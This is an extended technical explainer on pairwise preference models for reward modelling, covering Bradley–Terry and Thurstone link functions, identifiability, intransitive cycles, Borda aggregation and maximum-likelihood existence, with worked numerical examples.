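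Yellott's 1977 paper also derives Gumbel noise from an assumption weaker than Luce's axiom. If someone can choose coffee, tea or milk, and a waiter then brings ten identical cups of each, it seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. Among models with independent noise from a common distribution, only those with Gumbel noise keep the choice probabilities the same for every number of copies. In the bus example, only one option is duplicated, and Gumbel noise gives the wrong answer.

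All these results depend on the noise being independent across responses. Without independence, the distribution of the noise is not identifiable from choices, because adding the same random amount to every response's utility changes no choice, whatever the distribution of that amount. This hardly matters for a developer who only wants to predict pairwise choices, which depend only on F, but it does matter when the developer uses a model fitted to pairs to predict which of several responses people would like best.

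### The unit of the score

If we double every score and all the noise, the condition for choosing A becomes 2u_A + 2ε_A > 2u_B + 2ε_B, which is equivalent to the original condition, so no choice probability changes. The data therefore cannot determine the size of the scores and the size of the noise separately. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this problem by fixing the size of the noise, which then sets the unit for the scores. A score gap of 1 is about 0.55 standard deviations of the difference in noise.

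A fitted gap therefore measures the perceived difference in quality relative to the noise in annotators' choices. Suppose careful and rushed annotators see the same difference in quality between A and B, but the rushed ones have twice as much noise. The careful annotators choose A 73.1% of the time and the rushed ones 62.2%. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to each group separately gives gaps of 1 and 0.5. Here the gaps differ only because of the noise, but the same data would arise if both groups were equally consistent and the rushed annotators saw half the difference. We can't determine from the choices alone which explanation is true.

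Noise can also differ between items. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927) gives an example with three specimens, A, B and C, in increasing order of excellence. The noise for B is 1.5 times the noise for A, and the noise for C is 1.5 times the noise for B. The gap from B to C is also 1.5 times the gap from A to B, so people prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time. A model with the same noise for every item would wrongly make the two gaps equal. A similar error could occur with chatbot responses if people judge long answers less consistently than short ones.

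The arbitrary unit does not affect which response has the higher score, but it can affect a language model trained on the scores, because training weighs score differences against other goals.

### What depends on the link function

Under the Bradley–Terry model, probabilities of 0.731 and 0.881 imply utility gaps of 1 and 2. This 2:1 ratio depends on the logistic curve. If the noise is instead normal, with units chosen so that the probability is Φ of the gap, a probability of 0.731 implies a gap of 0.616. Doubling that gap to 1.232 gives a probability of 0.891 rather than 0.881.

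A difference of one percentage point is hard to detect. Even if we knew exactly how often A beats B and B beats C, we would need about 4,000 comparisons of A with C for the difference to reach two standard errors. If we had to estimate all three probabilities, we would need about 9,000 comparisons of each pair. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data about equally well in practice.

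The next table starts from a gap that gives a probability of 0.731 under each kind of noise, then multiplies the gap by two and by five. Exponential noise, which often describes waiting times, gives the same predictions for pairs as a threshold model of choice that the zoologist Richard Dawkins proposed in 1969.

| Noise | Original gap | Twice the gap | Five times the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.731 | 0.855 | 0.977 |
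| Gumbel (Bradley–Terry) | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.993 |
| Normal (Thurstone) | 0.731 | 0.891 | 0.999 |

Yellott notes that all three models fit Dawkins's own pairwise data very well. The models' predictions differ most for rare upsets. At five times the gap, the weaker response wins about once in 44 comparisons with exponential noise, once in 150 with Gumbel noise and once in nearly 1,000 with normal noise. A developer who extrapolates from close contests to lopsided ones therefore relies heavily on the assumed curve.

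The same is true of scores inferred from lopsided results. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model but click the wrong button in 2% of comparisons. The probability that A wins is then 0.02 + 0.96·σ(u_A − u_B), which never exceeds 98%. Even with unlimited data, fitting the usual formula to a single pair without accounting for misclicks would give an estimated gap of 0.95 when the true gap was 1, but only 3.6 when it was 5.

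### Leaving the link unspecified

One way to address this problem is to estimate the link function along with the scores. Statisticians call a model that does this semiparametric, because the scores are ordinary parameters while the link function can have any shape within broad limits.

In the sky example, annotators choose A over B as often as they choose B over C. If F is the same for both pairs and strictly increasing, equal probabilities mean equal gaps, so the gap from A to C is twice the gap from A to B. We can therefore recover scores of 2, 1 and 0, up to a shift and a change of unit, without assuming that F is logistic. This depends on the scores being evenly spaced. If annotators chose B over C only 60% of the time, we could infer that the gap from B to C was smaller than the gap from A to B, but not how much smaller.

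With a rich enough set of responses, even spacing is no longer necessary. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, gives a proof for language models. Suppose two sets of scores fit the same choice probabilities, each with its own link function. The gaps in one set must then be an increasing function m of the gaps in the other. In both sets, the gap from A to C is the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C, so m must satisfy

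m(s + t) = m(s) + m(t).

An increasing function satisfies this for all s and t only if it multiplies by a constant, so the two sets of scores differ only by a change of unit and a separate shift for each prompt. The proof requires triples of responses in which annotators compare all three pairs. Across these triples, score gaps of every relevant size must occur alongside every sufficiently small gap. The proof also requires the same link function for all prompts. If people judge poetry less consistently than arithmetic, for example, the scores for the two may be in different units.

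*Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different source of information, a covariate that gives one side an advantage and varies from one comparison to the next. This approach also works for a small, fixed set of items. The probability that A wins becomes F(u_A − u_B + γX), where X is the covariate and γ is the size of its effect.

For example, suppose a chatbot's response loses the same number of points for each second people wait for it. A developer could show A at various delays after B and find the delay at which annotators choose each response half the time. If that delay is four seconds, A's lead over B equals the points lost in four seconds of waiting. If the corresponding delay for B against C is two seconds, A's lead over B is twice B's lead over C. This calculation requires only that F(0) = 0.5 and that F is increasing,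 so the developer doesn't need to know the rest of the curve.

The covariate must vary continuously over a wide enough range. Song and colleagues give an example in which the gap between two scores is at most 1, the noise lies between −1 and 1, and the covariate always favors one response or the other by 2 to 5 points. The covariate then decides every comparison, so the data are compatible with any gap between 0 and 1. Similarly, we would learn nothing about the quality of either response if one were delayed by an hour every time. If the covariate can take any value between −5 and 5, the gap becomes identifiable.

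Both approaches still rely on a link function that depends only on the difference between two scores. Song and colleagues also need a suitable covariate, such as an experimentally varied delay, which ordinary preference datasets rarely include. Kallus mainly aims to train a language model without assuming a particular link function, so the method never needs to estimate the scores separately.

### Three readings of the noise

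The mathematics is the same whatever the noise represents. If annotators choose A over B 73.1% of the time, the cause could be slips, moods or differences between people.

If the noise consists of slips, everyone would prefer A on careful reflection, and the 27% who chose B did so by mistake, because they skimmed, misunderstood or clicked the wrong button. Halpern and colleagues describe standard reward modelling in similar terms, saying that it treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noisy observations of a shared truth.

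If the noise consists of changes in mood, the same person wants a short explanation on some days and enjoys digressions on others. B is then the better response for that person at the moment they choose it, so the choice is not a mistake. Thurstone's work is compatible with this reading. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* applies first of all to one observer who judges each pair many times, and *Three Psychophysical Laws* (1927) denies that such judgments have an objective standard of correctness. Thurstone describes the proportions in the law as "merely proportions of similar judgments".

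If the noise consists of differences between people, 73.1% of annotators always prefer A and 26.9% always prefer B. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues interpret random utility this way, as a description of how utilities vary across a population. The score is then measured in units of the spread of people's tastes, and a small gap in scores can mean that people disagree strongly, even if each of them finds the choice obvious.

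When each annotator judges a pair only once, all three explanations can produce identical data. Thurstone's *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* (1931) treats repeated judgments by one person and single judgments by each member of a group as interchangeable, and predicts a slight majority for the better specimen in both cases. The choice between these methods may not matter much for measuring handwriting or the loudness of tones.

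The source of the noise matters to a developer deciding what a chatbot should write. If the noise consists of slips, the chatbot should give everyone A, but if it consists of differences between people, doing so leaves 27% of users with the response they like less. Asking the same annotators again can help distinguish stable disagreement from inconsistency, but it is less useful for separating slips from moods, since both make one person's answers vary. An annotator who rereads the pair and says their first answer was an error provides better evidence of a slip.

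Differences between annotators also make it hard to defend the assumption that noise is independent. An annotator who likes digressions will tend to favour every response that digresses, so the noise terms for those responses are correlated across annotators, as they are for the two red buses.

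## When a single score can reproduce the choices, and what is learned when it cannot

Comparing three responses in pairs gives three choice probabilities, but the Bradley–Terry model has only two free score gaps to fit them, so the third probability must follow from the other two. Annotators' choices may not fit this pattern, especially if their tastes differ, but training a reward model on those choices will still produce a set of scores.

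### The cycle condition

Let ℓ(A, B) be the log-odds that A beats B. If the responses have Bradley–Terry scores, then ℓ(A, B) = r_A − r_B, and the scores cancel when we go around a loop from A to B to C and back to A:

ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C) + ℓ(C, A) = (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0.

Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds sum to zero around a loop of any length. Conversely, if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of compared responses, we can set one response's score to 0 and find the others by adding up log-odds along a chain of comparisons. Any two chains between the same two responses form a loop, so both give the same score. Bradley–Terry scores therefore exist if and only if the log-odds are finite and sum to zero around every loop.

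Pukdee and colleagues state the condition in terms of the frequencies of triples. There must be a single positive function h such that P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′) for every pair in the data. The score is then log h.

In the sky example, the log-odds are 1 for A against B, 1 for B against C and 2 for A against C, so the sum around the loop is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If annotators chose A over C only 80% of the time, the log-odds for A against C would be 1.39 and the sum would be 0.61, so no three scores could reproduce all three probabilities.

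The condition is harder to meet as the number of responses grows. As Fang and colleagues point out, n responses have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities but only n − 1 free score gaps. Ten responses have 45 probabilities and 9 gaps, so the probabilities must satisfy 36 independent restrictions.

Data without loops cannot violate the condition. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that some public datasets compare only two responses to each prompt. The gap between two scores can reproduce any single probability other than 0 or 1, so each prompt in such a dataset fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly and provides no evidence for it.

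### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Two less demanding conditions are also common. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that A also beat C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that A beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

| A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Weak | Strong | Bradley–Terry |
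|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73.1% | 73.1% | 88.1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 73.1% | 73.1% | 80% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | Yes | No | No |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | No | No | No |

Strong stochastic transitivity holds in every model where the choice probability is an increasing function of a score difference, because the score gap from A to C is at least as large as the gap from A to B or from B to C. The probabilities in the second row satisfy this condition and could come from scores with a different link function. The probabilities in the third row violate it, so no increasing link function could produce them from scores. They still put the responses in order, since A beats both B and C, and B beats C. The probabilities in the last row don't give a consistent order.

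### Responses from two independent sources

Some datasets satisfy the cycle condition because of how developers build them. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a score exists whenever the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws, given the prompt. Let p⁺(y | x) be the probability of drawing y as the chosen response and p⁻(y | x) the probability of drawing it as the rejected one. The frequency of the prompt cancels from the ratio of triples, which leaves

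P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = [p⁺(y | x) / p⁻(y | x)] / [p⁺(y′ | x) / p⁻(y′ | x)].

This has the required form, so the score is r(x, y) = log(p⁺(y | x) / p⁻(y | x)), up to a constant for each prompt.

The developer described earlier takes chosen responses from a good generator and rejected ones from a bad generator. The good one writes A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the bad one with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. Each response's score is the log of the ratio of its two probabilities, which gives log 5 = 1.61 for A, log 1 = 0 for B and log(1/3) = −1.10 for C. The gap from A to C is 2.71, so A is chosen over C in 94% of the triples that contain both. These scores describe how the two generators differ and may not match what readers think of the responses.

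Independence is sufficient for a score to exist, but not necessary. Suppose a developer always pairs responses of similar length and annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The lengths of the chosen and rejected responses are then correlated, so the responses are not independent, but a score still exists. The theorem has only a partial converse. Whenever a score exists, some other dataset with independent draws has the same conditional choice probabilities.

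Pukdee and colleagues warn about datasets in which someone creates the chosen response by editing the rejected one, because this makes the two strongly dependent. Dependence alone doesn't rule out a score, as the example of length shows. But if the edited version always counts as the winner, its log-odds against the original are infinite. Edits can also form a cycle. An editor who fixes whatever seems worst might add detail to a terse answer, add headings to a detailed one, and cut an answer full of headings back to a terse one. The editor may see each edit as an improvement, but no score can increase at every step of a cycle.

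Independence is hard to test directly for whole texts, although standard statistical tests exist for simpler data.

### What fitting produces when no score exists

To see what happens when the cycle condition fails, consider the contribution of one pair to the loss in conditional fitting. Let q be the pair's share of all comparisons, ω the true probability that y beats y′, and p the model's probability, σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)). With unlimited data, the pair contributes

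q · [−ω log p − (1 − ω) log(1 − p)].

Adding and subtracting ω log ω + (1 − ω) log(1 − ω) inside the brackets splits this into q · H(ω) + q · D(ω‖p), where

H(ω) = −ω log ω − (1 − ω) log(1 − ω),

D(ω‖p) = ω log(ω / p) + (1 − ω) log((1 − ω) / (1 − p)).

H is the entropy of the choice, which measures its randomness and doesn't depend on the scores. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probability is from the true one. It is zero when p = ω and positive otherwise. Summed over all pairs, the loss is a constant plus the average KL divergence, weighted by the comparison distribution, as Pukdee and colleagues showed. Training therefore moves the scores toward the closest Bradley–Terry approximation of the true probabilities.

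The constant makes it hard to spot a poor fit from the loss alone. For a choice with a true probability of 73.1%, even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.58.

In the third row of the table above, A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. The log-odds are 2.20, 2.20 and 0.41, so the sum around the loop is 3.99 and no scores fit all three pairs. If annotators only compare A with B and B with C, the fitted gap from A to C is 4.39, and the model predicts that A beats C 99% of the time. The model fits both observed pairs perfectly, so new comparisons of the same pairs would not reveal the error.

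If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the scores have to compromise. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to each score to zero gives

Σ_j q_ij · (p_ij − ω_ij) = 0 for every response i,

where the sum runs over the other responses j. Each response's predicted overall win rate must therefore equal its actual one. A wins 90% of its comparisons with B and 60% of those with C, or 75% on average. Because A beats B as often as B beats C, the two gaps have the same size d, and the condition becomes σ(d) + σ(2d) = 1.5. The solution is d = 0.76, which predicts 68% for A over B and 82% for A over C. The average is right, but the model treats A against C as the most one-sided pair when it is really the closest.

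| Share of comparisons (A with B, B with C, A with C) | Predicted A over B | Predicted B over C | Predicted A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| One third each | 68% | 68% | 82% |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 57% | 57% | 64% |
| *True probability* | *90%* | *90%* | *60%* |

Preferences are the same in every row, and only the developer's choice of pairs differs. When no single score can reproduce the preferences, unlimited data still determine a best-fitting score gap between A and B, but its value depends on which comparisons the developer collected.

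Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data. They created 16 items, used each one as both a prompt and a response, and gave every combination a true score between −1 and 1. They then altered the choice probabilities in loops of three responses, making each response win slightly more often against the next and slightly less often against the previous one. This kept each response's total number of wins the same, so the best-fitting scores did not change, but no scores could reproduce the altered probabilities exactly. The table shows the root-mean-square error in the scores and the average error in the probabilities, in percentage points.

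| Training triples | Score error, original | Score error, altered | Probability error, original | Probability error, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 4.3 | 8.1 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 2.8 | 6.6 |

With more data, the learned scores approached the same target in both cases. The probability error stayed much larger for the altered data, where part of it is permanent. That error was still falling slowly at the largest sample, so the permanent part is somewhat below 6.6 points. The researchers chose the size of the alteration, so the experiment confirms the mathematics but doesn't indicate how badly the model fits real preferences.

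### Random label flips

Annotators' mistakes can also violate the cycle condition, even if their real preferences satisfy it. If a fraction f of labels flip at random, the recorded probability that A beats B is

f + (1 − 2f) · σ(r_A − r_B).

Rare misclicks mainly distort large gaps, but frequent ones also distort ordinary gaps, and by different proportions. With f = 20%, a true gap of 1 gives a recorded probability of 63.9%, which looks like a gap of 0.57. A true gap of 2 gives 72.8%, which looks like 0.99. In the sky example, the apparent gaps from A to B and from B to C add up to 1.14, while the apparent gap from A to C is only 0.99, so no Bradley–Terry scores fit.

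The fitted model predicts choices accurately but underestimates the gaps between scores. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting gaps are 0.52 and 1.04, about half the true ones, yet each predicted probability is only about one percentage point from the recorded one.

Flips also preserve strong stochastic transitivity, because the formula above is also an increasing link function. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use this function in a slightly different form, where the chooser sometimes decides by tossing a fair coin. Tossing a coin in 40% of comparisons is equivalent to flipping 20% of labels, since half of the tosses match the choice the chooser would have made.

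A modeller can estimate the flip rate along with the scores. With three responses, there are three unknowns and three probabilities, so no data is left over to check whether flips are the right explanation. Four responses make a check possible because they give six probabilities for four unknowns.

### Mixed populations and the Borda count

Pooling people with different tastes can violate the condition too. Suppose annotators rank a short, a medium and a long answer to a user's request for an explanation. Sixty percent like brevity and rank them short, medium, long. The other 40% like detail, but not too much, and rank them medium, long, short. The short answer then beats each of the others 60% of the time, while the medium one always beats the long one.

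If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives medium the highest score. It predicts that medium beats short 58% of the time, although 60% of annotators prefer short.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general result that explains this. As Xiao and colleagues describe it, the fitted scores rank responses in the same order as their Borda counts. The Borda count, a classical voting rule, sums a response's probabilities of beating each of the others. Here medium has 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, short has 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and long has 0.4.

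The result follows from the condition on win rates in the previous example. When annotators compare all pairs equally often, the condition is

Σ_k σ(r_i − r_k) = Borda count of i, summing over the other responses k.

Adding σ(0) = 0.5 to both sides extends the sum to all responses, including i. The left side is then the same increasing function of r_i for every response, so a higher Borda count means a higher score. With unequal comparison frequencies, the ranking by score can differ from the ranking by Borda count.

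Xiao and colleagues treat this as a failure because short is a Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each alternative. The strongest argument against the Borda count is that medium beats short only when the long answer is included, even though nobody prefers long to medium. If the developer removes long, short gets the higher score. But medium is a reasonable compromise if everyone must get the same answer, since it is nobody's last choice.

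Some populations have no Condorcet winner. If a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the group's choices form a cycle. If each pair is compared equally often, the three fitted scores are equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair.

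Xiao and colleagues also offer a reason why training on scores works well in practice. Developers usually pay for only one label per pair, and the paper proves that the fitted scores then rank first any response that wins all its comparisons. But this guarantee applies to the recorded labels, not to the population's preferences. If one annotator compares short with medium, there is a 40% chance that the label favours medium. A reward model trained on many similar prompts would tend to average such labels, so its ranking would again follow the Borda count.

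Their remedy for pairs with several labels is a majority vote on each pair before fitting. The scores then rank responses by how many others they beat in majority votes (the Copeland rule), so short comes first. However, the vote treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% one. If the majority choices form a consistent ranking, the best-fitting gaps between scores also grow without limit, so they no longer measure the strength of preference. Neither approach identifies who prefers which answer, which requires a model of the differences between people.

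### Evidence of cycles in people and language models

In Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments, some people's choices between gambles violated transitivity. They picked the gamble with the larger prize when the chances of winning were nearly equal, but the one with the better chance when the chances were far apart. As a result, they could prefer each gamble in a series to the next, yet prefer the last to the first. Tversky selected participants who seemed likely to behave this way, so the experiments show that such cycles are possible but not how common they are. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues later argued that most choices of this kind fit people whose rankings are transitive at any moment but vary from one occasion to the next.

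Chawla and colleagues analysed data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. These data also suggest a mixture of rankings. The best-fitting mixture has three components. The largest, with a weight of 59%, favours sparing children and pregnant women. The second, with a weight of 26%, favours sparing doctors, executives and other high-status people who obey the law, and the third is small. This is evidence of real disagreement that a single score cannot represent, but not of cyclic preferences in any individual.

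Chawla and colleagues tested strong stochastic transitivity itself only in language models, which many developers now use as judges in place of people. They asked seven openly available models to compare jokes, Moral Machine dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, with 50 items per task, four wordings of the question and both display orders. They measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity and compared this with simulations in which choices depended on a single score plus noise.

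The models' shortfalls were larger than noise would explain, even with the wording and order held fixed. The average excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, to about 9 points, for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

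Questions of fact also produced violations. A mixture fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers ranked Denver third among the 50 cities in two components and 41st in the largest component. Strong stochastic transitivity was violated in 13.8% of the triples that included Denver, compared with 5.7% of all triples. In most cases, mixtures of consistent rankings predicted unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking.

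These results count against any single-score model, not just one with a logistic link function. They are not quite conclusive, because the simulations substitute each item's average win rate for its unknown score, which is only approximately valid. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a mixture of rankings from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

Simple counts of cycles are weaker evidence. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports that language models gave cyclic judgments of long answers at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. But comparing each pair of the three sky responses once would produce a cycle about 13% of the time, even though their scores fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Rates like these could therefore come entirely from noise in comparisons between responses of similar quality.

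*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) tried to get around this by measuring how the rate of cycles changes with the number of items, but its result is not evidence against a score. Three small language models compared homeless households or emergency patients to decide who had priority. The share of triples that formed a cycle stayed roughly constant as the number of items grew. The paper contrasts this with a Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced scores, where the share falls toward zero as items are added because most of them are then far apart. However, the study varied the number of items by taking random subsets of the same cases, and a random subset has, on average, the same share of cyclic triples as the full set, regardless of how the choices were made.

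### General preference models

A general preference model takes two responses together and outputs the probability that one beats the other, so it can represent cycles. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version that assigns each response a list of numbers. In the simplest case, response i has two numbers, a_i and b_i, and the log-odds that it beats response j are

ℓ(i, j) = a_i · b_j − b_i · a_j.

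Swapping the responses reverses the sign, as it should. If b is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, a_i − a_j. The formula can also produce a cycle. If each response's pair of numbers is drawn as an arrow, three arrows of length 1 pointing 120 degrees apart give a cycle in which each response beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time.

Two numbers per response cannot always reproduce the choices. Suppose a fourth response beats all three members of a cycle. In the formula, a response beats those whose arrows lie less than half a turn counterclockwise from its own, so the three arrows would have to fit within the same half-turn. Arrows within a half-turn can only form an ordinary ranking, not a cycle.

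*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tested this case with synthetic preferences built from UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt. The model with two numbers failed to learn the cycle. Models that could represent the cycle first learned to recognise the dominant response, which raised their accuracy from about 50% to 75%, and then learned the cycle, which raised their accuracy toward 100%. A design that combines an ordinary score with a separate cyclic part learned the first stage faster and ended up more accurate than a general model with four numbers per response. The experiment shows that models can learn cycles, but it does not show that real annotators produce them, because the researchers created the cycles.

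Without a score, a developer also needs a new definition of the best response. One approach, Nash learning, looks for a mixture of responses that does as well as possible against the strongest opposing mixture while staying close to the original language model. If three responses form a symmetric cycle and the original model writes them equally often, the solution is to give each one a third of the time. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that this goal is pessimistic because it assumes a worst-case opponent that users may never face.

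Koriyama and Liang also show when the choice of method matters. They measure the cyclic part of the preferences as the largest error left by the scores that best reproduce the log-odds. In the example with probabilities of 90%, 90% and 60%, the error is 1.33 for each of the three pairs, a third of the loop's sum of 3.99. When this error is small, Nash learning gives nearly the same language model as training on a score equal to each response's average log-odds against the original model's responses. To a first approximation, the difference between the two models is proportional to the cyclic part.

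Scores also have practical advantages. Ranking 16 responses takes 16 scores, or 120 predictions if a general model compares every pair. If a dataset has only two responses per prompt, it contains no loops for a general model to learn from, so any cycles the model predicts come from its assumptions about how prompts resemble each other. If the problem is disagreement among annotators, a general model can reproduce the 60% preference for the short answer over the medium one, but it can't identify which annotators have that preference.

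A single score is therefore a sensible default for human preferences until a developer finds cycles large enough to matter. Finding them takes many comparisons. In the sky example, if annotators chose A over C 80% of the time instead of 88.1%, the loop's sum of 0.61 would reach three standard errors only after about 400 comparisons of each pair. The case for a general model is stronger when language models are the judges, because in that case the evidence against a single score is better and extra comparisons are cheap.

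## Recovering the scores of a fixed set of responses

Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly for a fixed list of responses to one prompt. How much we can learn about their scores then depends on which pairs annotators compare. The comparison graph has a point for each response and a line between each pair that annotators compare. The graph is connected if we can follow lines from any response to any other.

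### What a connected graph determines

As we saw with 2, 1, 0 and 7, 6, 5, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the gaps between scores, so it doesn't change the choice probabilities. If the graph is connected, the comparisons determine the scores except for this constant.

To prove this, suppose that two sets of scores, r and r′, give the same probability for every pair that annotators compare. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so equal probabilities mean equal gaps:

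r_i − r_j = r′_i − r′_j, and therefore r′_i − r_i = r′_j − r_j.

The difference between r′ and r is therefore the same for any two responses joined by a line. Because the graph is connected, we can reach every response by moving along the lines, so the difference is the same for all responses and r′ is r plus a constant. The proof works for any known link function that is strictly increasing.

In the sky example, comparing A with B and B with C is enough to determine all three gaps, even if nobody compares A with C. In general, the gaps between n responses are identifiable from as few as n − 1 pairs, provided those pairs link all the responses together. Comparing more pairs makes the estimates more precise.

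### Separate groups of responses

Suppose the prompt has two more responses, D and E. Annotators compare them with each other, and D wins 73.1% of the time, but nobody compares either of them with A, B or C. D's score must therefore be 1 higher than E's. All three sets of scores in the table fit the data perfectly.

| A | B | C | D | E | Implied probability that A beats D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
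| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 10 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −9 | −10 | Over 99.99% |

The graph has two components, meaning connected groups with no lines between them, and we can add a different constant to the scores in each without changing the likelihood of the data. For n responses in k components, the data determine n − k independent score gaps, or three in this case. Bong and Rinaldo (2021) point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that no amount of data will determine how two responses in different groups rank.

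One new line is enough to join the groups. If annotators also compare C with D, and D wins 73.1% of the time, D must score 1 more than C, and only the first row still fits.

### Fixing the constant

To report scores for a connected graph, an analyst has to choose one value of the constant. This is called normalisation, and there are several common ways to do it:

- Setting one response's score to zero. With C as the reference, the scores are 2, 1 and 0.
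- Making the scores sum to zero, which gives 1, 0 and −1.
- Making the strengths e^r sum to one, as Hunter (2004) does in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*. The strengths are then 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, which are also the probabilities of choosing A, B and C from all three under Luce's formula.

More generally, Fang and colleagues note that an analyst can require any weighted sum of the scores to be zero, provided that the weights don't sum to zero. The rule r_A − r_B = 0 breaks this condition. It leaves the constant free and wrongly forces A and B to have equal scores.

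Normalisation doesn't affect the gaps between scores, but it does affect how precise individual scores appear. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives an example. Wu, Junker and Niezink used data from a survey at their university department, in which 52 people made 750 comparisons among 21 online activities. Their software used the first activity in the file, "Virtual Meeting", as the reference. People had compared it only eight times, so its score relative to the others was very uncertain. Because its score was fixed at zero, the other 20 scores all had very wide confidence intervals. When the scores were instead constrained to sum to zero, the interval for "Virtual Meeting" was wide and most of the others were fairly narrow.

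Wu and colleagues prove that the sum-to-zero rule minimises the total variance of the estimated scores, and recommend it for this reason. Another solution is to report the standard errors of the differences between scores, which are the same under every normalisation. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (2023) measures error this way, partly because doing so shows which pairs are hard to compare.

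### When no finite estimate exists

The usual method for estimating the scores is maximum likelihood, which picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. This is the same as the conditional fitting described earlier. A gap between two scores can be identifiable and still have no finite estimate from a limited sample.

Suppose A is compared only with B and wins all 20 comparisons. The probability of this result is σ(r_A − r_B)²⁰, which is 0.2% for a gap of 1, 38% for a gap of 3, 87% for a gap of 5 and 99.9% for a gap of 10. A larger gap always makes this result more probable, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap is infinite.

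The true gap could easily be 3, since a gap of 3 would produce a sample like this one 38% of the time. More data would solve the problem, because with that gap A would win 200 comparisons in a row less than once in 10,000 attempts. In the previous example, however, more comparisons of the same pairs would never let us estimate the gap between A and D.

In 1957, L. R. Ford gave the exact condition for a unique, finite estimate. However we divide the responses into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison, we must be able to follow arrows from any response to any other.

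Hunter explains why the condition is necessary. If one group wins every comparison with the other, doubling the strengths of the winning group's members makes those wins more probable and doesn't affect comparisons within either group. Each doubling adds 0.69 to those members' scores, and we can repeat it forever, so the likelihood has no maximum.

Whether the condition holds depends more on which responses win than on the number of comparisons. It fails if A never loses, even with ten thousand comparisons, but three comparisons satisfy it if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The estimated scores are then equal.

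The same problem occurs in logistic regression, where statisticians call it separation. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* uses this connection to test for separation in comparison data. No unique finite estimate exists if some set of scores, not all equal, gives the winner of every recorded comparison a score at least as high as the loser's.

### What a penalty or a prior adds

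A common remedy is regularisation, which penalises large scores. A ridge penalty subtracts Σ r_i² / (2s²) from the log-likelihood, where the analyst chooses s. This is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any data, that each score comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s (a Bayesian prior), and then picking the most probable scores given the data.

The penalty always produces a finite estimate, but for A's 20 wins, that estimate depends heavily on s.

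| Prior standard deviation s | Estimated gap | Predicted probability that A beats B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 93.4% |
| 3 | 4.39 | 98.8% |
| 10 | 6.43 | 99.8% |

The 20 wins are evidence that the gap isn't small, since a gap of 1.8 would produce such a run only about 5% of the time. But they place no upper limit on the gap, so the limit comes from the prior.

Some priors, such as the beta-separable prior that Fang and colleagues describe, have the same effect as adding fictitious comparisons to the dataset. In the simplest version, we give each side one extra win. A's 20–0 record against B becomes 21–1, and the estimated gap is log 21, or about 3.04.

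Another option is to cap the scores. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) assume a known limit on the size of the scores and show that without one, the worst-case error of any method is infinite. If the cap allowed a gap of at most 6, the estimated gap from A's 20 wins would be exactly 6.

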